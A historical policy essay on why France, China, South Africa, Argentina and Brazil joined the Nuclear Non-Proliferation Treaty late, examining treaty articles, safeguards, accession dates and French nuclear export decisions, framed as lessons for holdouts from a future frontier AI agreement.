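# Why France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty late, and what would bring states into an AI agreement they had refused

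## The treaty and what its five late joiners had at stake

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It lets five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and bars all other members from having any. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, membership rose from 46 states in 1970 to 91 in 1975 and has since reached 190.

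France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all had advanced nuclear programmes and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades. They joined between July 1991 and September 1998. Any agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is likely to face holdouts, which are states that could join and matter to the agreement's success, but refuse. How far the nuclear cases help with such holdouts depends on exactly what the five states had refused and what they gave up by joining.

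### What members promise

The full text, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the United Nations office for disarmament (UNODA), has eleven articles. Five of them contain most of the bargain.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also undertake not to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear-weapon state may not build a bomb under a civilian label. In the 1960s engineers took seriously the idea of digging canals and harbours with nuclear blasts, and a device for that purpose is physically a bomb. Article V instead offered these states the benefits of other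 countries' peaceful explosions at low cost, but interest in such explosions faded and the article now has no practical effect.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, for the inspection of its nuclear material. In return, under Article IV, all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

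Article VI commits every member, armed or not, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline for results. In his April 1992 report to the French Senate on joining the treaty, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, Senator Guy Cabanel judged that the recent American and Soviet cuts owed more to the end of the East-West confrontation than to promises under the NPT (Cabanel, 1992).

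States that joined could still leave, because Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Members were also due to decide after 25 years whether to prolong the treaty, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Of the five late joiners, only Brazil joined after the treaty had become permanent.

### The cut-off date and the two classes of member

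Article IX.3 determines which set of promises a state takes on. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The treaty recognizes a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Popular summaries often state this rule loosely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), for instance, describes the five nuclear-weapon states as those that possessed nuclear weapons when the treaty was signed in 1968. Under the actual rule, a state that had a bomb in 1966 but had not tested it by the cutoff would have to disarm to join. The same applies to a state that first tested later, as India did in 1974. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had nuclear weapons when they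 were Soviet republics, and in May 1992 they too committed themselves to joining as non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cutoff, so no state could still qualify by rushing a test.

Changing the date was never realistic either. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Members have never amended the text.

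The five states therefore joined on two different sets of terms. France had exploded its first device in 1960 and China in 1964, so both met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. They could have signed in 1968 and kept their arsenals, and the text was the same when they accepted it in 1992. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had not exploded a device before 1967, so they could join only by renouncing nuclear explosives and opening their nuclear material to the IAEA. South Africa had to destroy bombs it already had. The nuclear-armed states still outside the treaty would have to join on the same terms, as the Arms Control Association notes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*.

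The treaty's direct demands on France and China were small. They had to refrain from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, require inspections on their nuclear exports, and accept the loose duty to negotiate. The inspection duty in Article III.1 applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so any inspection a nuclear-weapon state accepts at home is voluntary. China had already accepted some. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a safeguards agreement with the IAEA as in force since September 1989, two and a half years before China joined the NPT.

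### Inspecting everything, or only listed items

"Safeguards" is the treaty's word for inspection. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts against what they find on site. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa differed from ordinary members in how much of their material went into those accounts.

Article III.1 requires full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. Source material is chiefly natural uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium. Enriched uranium has been processed to raise its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low enrichment produces reactor fuel, and the same process taken further produces material for a bomb.

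The narrower kind of inspection covers only particular items, usually imported ones. Article III.2 forbids every member, including the nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material involved comes under safeguards. Because the rule binds the seller, it also applies to sales to states that never joined. Sellers needed to agree on which goods the rule covered, so a group of supplier states, the Zangger Committee, drew up a list. It became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA inspection. The IAEA published the list in September 1974.

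When a state outside the treaty buys a power reactor from a member, inspectors visit the reactor and follow its fuel. If the state then builds an enrichment plant from its own designs and feeds it with its own uranium, inspectors have no right to enter. The state can honour every safeguards agreement it has signed and still produce bomb material a few miles away. Full-scope safeguards remove that possibility in law, because the state must also account for the material in its home-built plant. This was probably the hardest part of the treaty to accept for a state that had put years of money and scientific pride into its own technology.

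Full-scope safeguards have legally covered more than inspectors could see in practice. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Checking that a state's declaration is correct does not establish that it is complete, meaning that the state has declared everything it should have. Completeness is much harder to establish in a country that has once made weapons material in secret.

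### How a state joins late, and when the five did

States present at the start of a treaty usually join in two steps, signing first and ratifying once they have approval at home. The NPT was open for signature only until it entered into force in March 1970. Since then, states have joined in a single step called accession, and each is bound from the day it deposits its formal instrument.

A state joining the treaty deposits its instrument of accession with a depositary, the authority that keeps the treaty's records. Most treaties have one depositary, but the NPT has three: the governments of the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, which took the Soviet Union's place. A state may deposit in London, Washington and Moscow on different days, and Article IX does not specify which deposit counts. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993)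 therefore registered France's London deposit as taking effect on 3 August 1992, provided that London was the effective deposit.

This made no difference for France, which deposited in Washington on the same day. For China it explains part of the confusion over dates. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992) records China's accession in London on 9 March 1992. The *Third Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992) adds a deposit in Washington on 17 March, and the American depositary's status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the same date. Cabanel gave 11 March, which matches neither deposit. The earliest recorded deposit is the sensible one to use, because the treaty binds a state from the day of deposit. The US State Department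 evidently agreed, since its statement of August 1992 dated China's adherence to 9 March rather than 17 March.

The government on Taiwan had signed the treaty in China's name in 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. Beijing declared both acts "illegal and null and void" in its instrument of accession, so the People's Republic joined as a new member and inherited nothing from the earlier signature.

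The table uses the depositaries' dates. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the Dutch government's register, has the same five.

| State | Accession | Class of membership | What it had built | Time since 1 July 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 10 July 1991 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Six complete nuclear devices, dismantled before accession | 23 years |
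| China | 9 March 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state | A tested arsenal | 23 years 8 months |
| France | 3 August 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state | A tested arsenal | 24 years 1 month |
| Argentina | 10 February 1995 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Its own enrichment technology, no explosive device | 26 years 7 months |
| Brazil | 18 September 1998 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Its own enrichment technology, no explosive device | 30 years 2 months |

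South Africa gave up the most of the five states and joined first. France and China, which gave up very little, joined slightly later, and Argentina and Brazil, which had no bombs to destroy, joined last. What a state had to give up may still have mattered within each country, but it does not explain the order in which the five joined. The text of the treaty was the same throughout, so whatever changed was outside it.

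### Three explanations and what each predicts

Three explanations of that change are worth testing. The cause may be a state's surroundings, its government, or its association with the other states that stay outside the treaty.

The security explanation is that states joined because the threats they faced had changed. A state refuses while membership would make it less safe, and joins once it would not. For a state that must forgo weapons, this happens when the danger its bomb was meant to counter recedes, or when someone else offers protection against it. This cannot explain why France or China joined, because the treaty let them keep their arsenals. For them, the explanation has to be that the prospect of new nuclear powers had become more worrying. In either case, a state should join soon after an identifiable change in threat, whoever is in office. The explanation would be weakened if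 a state kept refusing long after the threat had gone, or joined when the threat had not changed.

The regime explanation is that states joined because their regimes changed. "Regime" here means a state's form of government and its ruling coalition, so an ordinary election that replaces one president with another of similar backing does not count as a change. New rulers may want foreign investment or firmer control over their armed forces, and may see membership as a way to get it where their predecessors saw only a constraint. If this explanation is right, a state joins after its regime changes, even if it faces the same threat as before, and stays out if its regime does not change. The explanation is fairly easy to refute, since a single state that joins under the rulers who had refused is a counterexample. However, rulers who expect to lose power may join before the handover to bind their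 successors. Such a case can support the explanation, but only with evidence that the rulers expected to lose power and joined for that reason. Without that requirement, joining either before or after a transition would count as confirmation.

The prestige explanation is that states joined because of what other states did. Staying outside the treaty had once signalled independence, but at some point it began to damage a state's standing. If so, states should join after their peers do, more or less regardless of local threats or who is in government. Accessions should cluster, or fall just before public occasions at which an outsider would look conspicuous, such as the 1995 conference on extending the treaty. A state's conduct might change very little, since membership itself is the goal. However, this explanation can fit too many cases. Membership passed 150 in 1992 and kept rising, so any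 late accession happened when few states remained outside. Supporting the explanation therefore requires evidence that a particular peer or occasion moved a state, and that the state's leaders cared.

Trade does not fit neatly under any of these explanations. When suppliers refuse to sell without full-scope safeguards, staying outside the treaty becomes more expensive, which is not a military threat, a new government or, strictly, a matter of standing. But rulers differ in how much weight they give that expense. If a state accepted the same export restrictions for years and gave way only under new rulers, this looks more like evidence for the regime explanation than for a separate economic one.

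The dates in the table cannot show which of the three explanations is right. The Cold War ended in the same few years that the treaty became nearly universal, so both the security and the prestige explanations roughly predict a cluster of accessions in the early 1990s. The order of events inside each state can separate the explanations, but the accession date is often the wrong date to use because the decision came earlier. France announced its decision on 3 June 1991, fourteen months before it deposited its instrument of accession. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided on accession on 29 December 1991, ten weeks before the deposit in London. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it acceded, so its decisive choice came earlier still.

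## Why the five states refused to join

The five governments gave many reasons for staying out of the treaty, but most were versions of three objections. The discrimination objection is that the treaty gives states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 rights that it denies to others. The entrenchment objection is that it protects the lead of the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted it. The loss objection is that a state has to give up something it wants in order to join, such as a technology, a trade, a secret or the option of building a bomb.

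Critics usually complained of discrimination and entrenchment together, but a state can make one complaint without the other. Although the treaty discriminated in France's favour, France could still object to an order run from Washington and Moscow.

Anyone trying to bring a holdout into a treaty needs to know whether it refuses on principle or out of self-interest. The reason is self-interest if the state would join, on terms as unequal as before, once someone removed the losses it would suffer by joining or compensated it for them. If it would still refuse, the reason is principle. Governments acting out of self-interest have an incentive to claim a principle in public, because they can win allies by complaining that a treaty is unfair but not by complaining about limits on their own enrichment plants. Their speeches are therefore weak evidence of motive. Private papers are better evidence,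 as are cases in which principle and self-interest would lead a state to different choices. A state that rejects a treaty it would benefit from is probably acting on principle, while one that also resists a fairer treaty with the same losses is probably protecting an interest.

### France

*The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential French Ministry of Foreign Affairs note dated 3 April 1968, reviewed the negotiations for French embassies before the United Nations debated the draft treaty. It concluded that the treaty was no real measure of disarmament and would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States".

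The diplomats put the entrenchment objection first. They wrote that the "main reason" for French reservations was the character that the two greatest nuclear powers had given to the whole affair. In their view, Washington and Moscow were using the treaty to consolidate the existing balance of power under their "dual control". The diplomats did not think the spread of nuclear weapons was desirable, and they did not want France to campaign against the treaty. They held that each state should decide for itself, since its own defence was at stake.

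The same note gives an "exceptional place" to West Germany. In 1954 the West German government had promised its allies not to make atomic weapons on its territory. The treaty would make that promise an obligation towards the Soviet bloc as well, which the French diplomats thought was Moscow's main objective. They did not call this a gain for France, but Jonathan Hunt, the historian who introduced the French documents in the Wilson Center's *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, concludes that it was one, because the treaty would put West Germany's non-nuclear status on an international footing and deepen its dependence on France.

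Francis Perrin, France's High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, had already made the point openly to the foreign minister in *French foreign policy in terms of atomic armaments* (1967). West Germany already had a stronger economy and stronger conventional forces than France. Perrin argued that if it also had a bomb, France would lose its leading position among the six members of the European Communities, and the Cold War might flare up again. He added that any new nuclear power would reduce the prestige France had gained from its own weapons.

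Perrin then listed what France would gain by signing. It would be recognized as a nuclear power several years before it expected to have a hydrogen bomb. Because the draft required no inspection of nuclear-armed states, foreign suppliers might gradually drop the peaceful-use conditions on their deliveries. Canada would also have no reason to demand controls on the natural uranium it sold to France. Staying out put plutonium supplies at risk. France needed about a ton of plutonium in 1970–71 for the first fuel load of Phénix, a prototype reactor, and Perrin expected a severe shortage until 1974. Yet he recorded that the government had decided not to sign "for reasons of general policy".

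This is strong evidence that France refused on principle. A senior official privately told the responsible minister about the material advantages of signing, and the government still refused. Perrin spoke for the atomic energy establishment and may have exaggerated how much it would benefit, but he had no obvious reason to invent a conflict between those benefits and government policy. An archive's summary of another diplomatic document, *Pages 111-112 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), also describes France as objecting to the principle of the treaty more than to its wording. If so, redrafting the treaty would not have persuaded France to join.

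A rival explanation, from the archive's summary of a confidential message, *Pages 56-57 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3-6* (2023), is that France stayed out mainly because it would not accept IAEA safeguards at home. The treaty did not require France to accept any, so this can be at most an indirect reason. The United States and Britain had voluntarily offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors, and French officials may have expected pressure to do the same after signing. That worry seems minor compared with Perrin's list.

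But the principle was partly self-interested. President Charles de Gaulle's government wanted freedom from superpower direction, which is a kind of standing. Hunt quotes a letter of August 1968 in which the Gaullist politician Michel Debré warned de Gaulle of "the danger of satellitism", economic as well as political.

France also lost little by refusing, because it could enjoy much of the treaty's benefit without signing. In Hunt's account, France was the only state in a position to veto the Security Council resolution that accompanied the treaty, and a veto might have made the whole project fail. France did not use it, partly because it hoped the treaty would bind West Germany and partly to protect its supply of American nuclear fuel. It then promised to behave as though it were a member.

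### China

China was much more vocal in its refusal. On 13 June 1968, the day after the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, the *People's Daily* attacked it in a commentary that Peking Review (1968) printed in English. The commentator called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty", which reminded Chinese readers of the treaties that foreign powers had forced on China in the nineteenth century. He complained that the superpowers could go on building bombs while other states lost the right to develop them for self-defence and faced limits even on peaceful nuclear energy. He also objected that the superpowers had not promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none.

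The commentator did not mention that China was on the privileged side of this inequality. He was objecting on behalf of other countries. Beijing may have been sincere, or it may have seen a chance to lead the states that the treaty left without nuclear weapons.

The commentator also objected on China's own behalf to the protection that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were offering non-nuclear states that signed. The commentator saw this as a plan to extend a "nuclear umbrella" over India and other neighbours and so encircle China. The language was extravagant, but the suspicion was not absurd. The French diplomats, who had no reason to flatter Beijing, also thought the Security Council resolution on these guarantees appeared to be aimed chiefly at China, whose seat on the Council Taiwan's government still held.

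A propaganda column written during the Cultural Revolution is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately thought, and no Chinese document as frank as Perrin's memorandum is available. China's response to an earlier treaty is better evidence. The commentator compared the NPT with the "tripartite treaty" of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. That treaty had no privileged class of members, but China denounced it anyway. China had not yet tested a bomb, so the ban would have seriously hindered its weapons programme. France, which also had tests to carry out, stayed out of the 1963 treaty too. Formal equality was evidently not enough for either country when its own weapons programme was at stake.

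The NPT put no such limit on China's arsenal. Article I would have stopped China from giving bombs to others, and Perrin recalled that Beijing had at one time talked of supplying them to Indonesia or helping it to build them. If China was serious, Article I would have ruled out something it intended to do. Hostility to both superpowers probably explains more of the refusal than legal inequality does. Peking Review (1976) was still running an item on the two superpowers titled "A Fraud to Cover Up Nuclear Arms Race" several years after China's relations with Washington, though not with Moscow, had begun to improve.

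### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil would have joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, so the inequality would have affected them directly. In a debate that the United Nations recorded after the Geneva negotiations of early 1968, one delegate complained that the negotiators had been quick only when the purpose was "disarming nations which were already disarmed". He argued that non-proliferation was really "non-armament", because it left existing arsenals alone.

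João Augusto de Araujo Castro, Brazil's ambassador to the United Nations from 1968 to 1971, developed this complaint into a general theory of world politics. In *Um mundo que também é nosso*, a study of Araujo Castro's thought, Vargas credits him with the idea of the "freezing of world power" and counts the rejection of the NPT among the policies he helped to shape. On this view, the treaty both distributed weapons unequally and fixed the ranking of states when Brazil expected to rise.

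Both countries also wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. In January 1968 their foreign ministers declared support for non-proliferation, as long as it did not restrict any form of peaceful nuclear energy. The Argentine diplomat Rodrigo Mallea, in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*, describes this as mainly a question of rights: if the nuclear powers could develop explosives for mining and engineering, every other state should be allowed to as well. French diplomats recorded strong protests from Brazil and India in Geneva, but these did not persuade the drafters.

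*The New Kellogg*, a 1967 commentary in Britain's *Spectator*, also took the loss of civil nuclear explosives seriously, and raised the concern that states without weapons programmes would miss out on their civilian by-products. Perrin thought the by-products argument plainly wrong, because West Germany, Japan and Italy had built modern industries without a bomb and were ahead of France in many fields.

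The many states that accepted the same unequal terms help show how much of the refusal was principle. In June 1968 a UN General Assembly committee voted 92 to 4 for the treaty resolution, with 22 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1968). The French diplomats explained this support by saying that most non-nuclear states could not have built a bomb anyway, and gained when their neighbours promised not to. Argentina and Brazil had serious nuclear programmes, so they would have given something up by accepting the unequal terms. But Canada and Sweden also had serious programmes and joined early, so technical ability cannot be the whole explanation.

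After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers tightened their rules. Mallea describes how Canada reopened its contracts for Argentina's second power reactor, while the United States tried to block Brazil's purchase of fuel technology from West Germany. A 1978 American law then required all customers to accept full-scope safeguards, which threatened both countries' imports of enriched uranium. Neither country gave in, and at the end of the 1970s each secretly began to develop the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle for itself, including uranium enrichment.

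Mallea presents this as the defence of a sovereign decision. Continuing to refuse as the disadvantages grew does look principled, but it also fits a state that wants its own enrichment technology more than imported fuel. Once the secret programmes had begun, full-scope safeguards would have exposed them, which gave each government a new reason to refuse.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, helps separate the two readings. It did not divide the Latin American states into two classes, and Argentina and Brazil had won an article allowing peaceful explosions. If those had been their only problems with the NPT, Tlatelolco should have satisfied them. Both signed it, but it did not apply fully to both until more than 25 years later. Mallea attributes the delay partly to reservations about the scope of safeguards and partly to outside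 powers' failure to commit themselves. Inspection was therefore an obstacle even under a more equal treaty.

This suggests that the two countries refused for several reasons, and that their interest in independent technology was a major one. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, reached a similar judgement about their later diplomacy. In her account, slow disarmament did not seem to be either country's main concern. Both worried more that rich states would use non-proliferation as a reason to withhold technology, a fear she connects with American pressure on suppliers in the 1970s and 1980s. Their interest in the technology does not show that they wanted a bomb, and Mallea rejects the suggestion that the two governments' arguments were a pretext for keeping a weapons option.

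### South Africa

South Africa's stated objections are usually described as commercial. It was a large exporter of uranium and had developed a secret enrichment process. It feared that inspectors might hamper the trade and reveal the process to competitors.

Other states had similar fears. The French note of 1968 describes the worry that the nuclear powers, which were exempt from inspection, would use the IAEA for economic espionage. West Germany and Italy led the resistance, and the drafters made concessions. Inspectors would track nuclear material rather than examine whole facilities, and they were not to hinder technological development. At West Germany's request, the preamble also encouraged using automatic instruments, which can monitor material without an inspector watching engineers work. West Germany and Italy joined in 1975. A South African government worried only about industrial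 secrets could have sought similar arrangements.

But the enrichment plant also produced the highly enriched uranium for the country's bombs, as Martha van Wyk notes in her history of American and South African nuclear relations. From then on secrecy protected both a commercial process and a weapons programme, and the government could mention only the process.

By September 1988 the foreign ministry was weighing the treaty against the worries of other parts of the state. Van Wyk cites a ministry memorandum from that month subtitled "Armscor/AEC Concerns Viewed from a DFA Standpoint". Armscor was the state arms manufacturer, the AEC was the atomic energy corporation, and the DFA was the foreign ministry. The organisations with reservations were the ones that made the weapons and the uranium. South Africa's refusal looks the most clearly self-interested of the five. Its commercial argument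 was not necessarily false from the start, though, because a uranium exporter had reason to make it with or without a bomb.

### Which objections events had answered

None of the five states won better terms in the treaty's text. By the time each joined, either events outside the treaty had removed the grounds for an objection, or the government no longer treated that objection as a reason to stay out.

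The entrenchment objection lost its force mainly because the Cold War ended. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and in July 1991 they signed START, a treaty that cut their long-range arsenals. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. By then, neither the dual control that French diplomats had complained of in 1968 nor the Soviet-American partnership that Beijing had denounced still existed. The timing only partly fits France, which announced its decision in June 1991, before START and the Soviet collapse but after the division of Europe into two blocs had broken down.

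The arms cuts also partly satisfied critics of the "already disarmed" bargain. The nuclear powers were finally giving up some weapons, although they still had thousands of warheads and no deadline for abolishing them.

Argentina and Brazil never won the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, but it mattered little by then because interest in the technology had gone. South Africa had feared industrial espionage, and the treaty's protections against it had not changed since 1968, but South Africa no longer had bombs to hide.

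Nothing had happened to resolve the discrimination objection. If anything, the legal inequality was harder to accept after the 1995 extension made it permanent, and Brazil still joined after that.

Brazil did not come to think the terms fair either, even after it joined. At the 2010 conference to review the treaty, its delegation called the NPT "unfair" in a statement reproduced by MR Online, and regretted that the five recognized nuclear powers were also the five permanent members of the Security Council. Perrin had thought this match natural, because both positions reflected the same special role in the world. To the Brazilians, it suggested that the bomb was a route to political importance. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, Brazil's diplomats were still pressing to reduce its "original asymmetry of rights and obligations", as DefesaNet's *Statement by Delegation of Brazil*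 shows. In 2022 Brazil accused the nuclear-weapon states of abandoning the "grand bargain" that had made the treaty possible.

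## Why France joined after years of promising to act like a member

France stayed outside the treaty for 24 years while promising to keep its rules. This is outside compliance, in which a state follows some or all of a treaty's rules without joining. Such a state can drop its promise at any time and decides for itself what the promise covers.

Perrin had recommended something close to this in 1967. In Hunt's account for the Wilson Center, he thought it "very important" that France publicly affirm its policy of never giving other countries nuclear explosives or helping to build them, though he did not advise signing. Armand Bérard, the French delegate to the United Nations, made a broader promise on 12 June 1968, when he told the General Assembly that France would abstain in the vote on the treaty but would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". *The treaty on the non-proliferation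 of nuclear weapons* (1968), a French diplomatic report on the debate in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, noted that nobody had publicly reproached France for abstaining and that the other nuclear powers were satisfied.

The promise committed France to little at home, because in practice the treaty mostly limits what a nuclear-weapon state sells or gives to others. French nuclear exports are therefore the test of whether France kept its promise.

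### Export controls without membership

France did not set up special bodies to control these exports until seven years after the pledge. In May 1975 the prime minister created a small interministerial group to examine every proposed sale of a large nuclear plant or sensitive equipment. In September 1976 the government added a Council on External Nuclear Policy, chaired by the president. Cabanel traces the council to the attention that planned sales to South Africa and Pakistan had attracted abroad. That October the council declared that France would not encourage the spread of nuclear weapons but would keep control of its own export policy. It also called on all suppliers to keep commercial competition from spreading the bomb.

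France was meanwhile helping to write international export rules. From early 1975 it met in London with the other main exporters, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When foreign minister Roland Dumas presented the accession bill, he explained that the group's guidelines required a buyer to promise peaceful use and accept IAEA inspection of the goods supplied (Dumas, 1992, *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes*). Cabanel describes the guidelines as covering all the buyer's installations. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of French policy, because France rejected that condition until 1991.

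The United States wanted suppliers to sell only to states that accepted full-scope safeguards. France was not alone in resisting American pressure for tighter controls. Sarkar (2018) describes opposition among the seven original members of the suppliers' group. French governments preferred to judge each sale separately. They argued that a general ban would push developing countries to trade nuclear technology with each other, or with China, beyond anyone's control. They also feared that buyers facing heavy demands would build their own uninspected enrichment and reprocessing plants.

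These arguments suited a country with reactors to sell, but they had some merit. Argentina and Brazil did begin secret enrichment programmes after suppliers tightened their terms. The refusal also did not clearly break the 1968 pledge, because Article III.2 expressly requires safeguards only on the material involved in a sale.

### The sales to Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq

The most serious test of the pledge was France's agreement in March 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. India had exploded a nuclear device less than two years earlier, so Pakistan had an obvious reason to want a bomb. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, about the sale. Sauvagnargues replied on 16 March that the sale was in keeping with the principles agreed in London and that he saw no reason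 not to sign, according to the editorial summary of the US Department of State's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). France and Pakistan concluded their agreement the next day.

In May, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told American television viewers that the sale had "all possible guarantees" against military use, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. This was defensible as a statement about inspection, which the agreement provided for. But inspectors cannot prevent a diversion of plutonium, only report it, and a government that already has a stock of it may need little time to make a weapon. In 1992 Cabanel was more critical than Giscard, finding that the agreement met the London rules on inspection and re-export but avoided any arrangements for physically protecting the goods. He also thought Pakistan's stated aim, a line of breeder reactors,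 was clearly incompatible with purely peaceful use.

France backed out of the contract slowly. Another decision on nuclear exports in December 1976 apparently left it alone, according to The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976), a New Zealand newspaper report. British officials noted that by early 1977 French officials were willing to cancel, but that work at the Chashma site was continuing, according to the summary of their file in NonProArchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023). In September 1978 a French official, André Jacomet, discussed the cancellation with an American negotiator. France refused to announce it for fear of a controversy at home, according to the archive's summary of Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978). Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978) records one of Giscard's staff telling the American embassy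 that Pakistan was by then looking for another country to help finish the plant.

Membership probably would not have prevented the sale. West Germany joined the treaty in 1975 and was selling Brazil reprocessing technology at about the same time. According to the British file, West Germany and Brazil were both resisting pressure to drop the sensitive parts of their deal, while France was already prepared to give up its own.

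France also sold South Africa two power reactors for Koeberg, near Cape Town. The IAEA could inspect the reactors, but not the enrichment plant that produced uranium for South Africa's bombs. A seller that demanded full-scope safeguards would have had to refuse the sale or persuade South Africa to open that plant to inspectors.

Iraq was a different case, because it had ratified the NPT in 1969 and had already promised to put all its nuclear material under inspection. France sold it a research reactor in the 1970s, which even the stricter American rule would have allowed. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, before it began operating.

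France seems to have largely kept the letter of its pledge, at least from 1976, when its voluntary compliance began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact*. France had promised to behave like the treaty's members, and several members were themselves selling sensitive technology on loose terms. Canada and the United States had become stricter, but Britain, one of the treaty's three depositaries, did not require full-scope safeguards from its customers until the same day France did.

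### How the decision was made

France began to take part in the treaty's meetings before it decided to join. It sent an observer to the fourth review conference, in Geneva in August 1990. Earlier that summer it had initiated a declaration on non-proliferation, which the European Community's leaders adopted in Dublin. The government later presented accession as the logical next step after such initiatives, in a written answer to a deputy's question (Assemblée nationale, *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*).

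The decision was less settled than that answer implies. On 8 May 1991 a British official, R. H. Smith, discussed French policy with a French official named Thiobaud. According to the summary in NonProArchive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95*, France was ready to demand full-scope safeguards from its customers, but two existing commitments stood in the way: renewable contracts to supply India with nuclear fuel, and an agreement in principle with Pakistan that had not yet produced firm contracts. The French government was still choosing between joining the treaty at once and putting off a decision until 1994, the year before the conference on extending it.

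Thiobaud and Smith also discussed France's isolation. Since Spain joined in November 1987, France had been the only one of the European Community's twelve members outside the treaty, and the Community was now moving towards a common foreign and security policy. One argument for delay was that joining might weaken France's case against making nuclear export controls a Community matter, because the treaty's export rules are much the same for armed and unarmed members.

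Less than four weeks later, on 3 June, President François Mitterrand announced that France would join. The announcement is one sentence in a three-page arms control plan, which a French diplomat sent to the United Nations the same day (de La Sablière (1991), in *Plan de maîtrise des armements et de désarmement*). In that sentence, France declared that it already applied all the treaty's requirements, had decided in principle to sign, and wanted every other state to join. The rest of the plan covers chemical and biological weapons, missiles, conventional arms sales and regional security agreements.

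France and Britain both adopted full-scope safeguards as a rule for nuclear exports on 24 September 1991, the date that Dumas gives for France and a British minister gave for Britain in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 October 1991 vol 196 cc294-5W* (1991). Smith had suggested a joint announcement, and the French were interested, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 177-96* (2023). Under the rule, France could no longer sign new contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria or Cuba unless they opened all their nuclear installations to the IAEA. The rule did not apply to existing contracts, which dealt with the difficulty over those with India, and France could still make exceptions for the safety of existing plants.

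Cabanel attributes this change to the decision to join. The British record suggests otherwise, since France had accepted full-scope safeguards in principle while still undecided about the treaty. Dumas also told parliament that joining would require no new French rules on nuclear supplies. The government presented its bill in January 1992, Cabanel's committee approved it on 15 April, and France deposited its instrument of accession on 3 August.

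### Which causes fit the timing

The Gulf War shaped the announcement. The fighting had ended in February 1991, and Western troops had faced weapons their own countries had sold to Iraq. On 29 May President George H. W. Bush proposed an arms control plan for the Middle East. French officials told reporters the plan was too narrow, and some thought it favoured Israel. Mitterrand published his worldwide alternative five days later.

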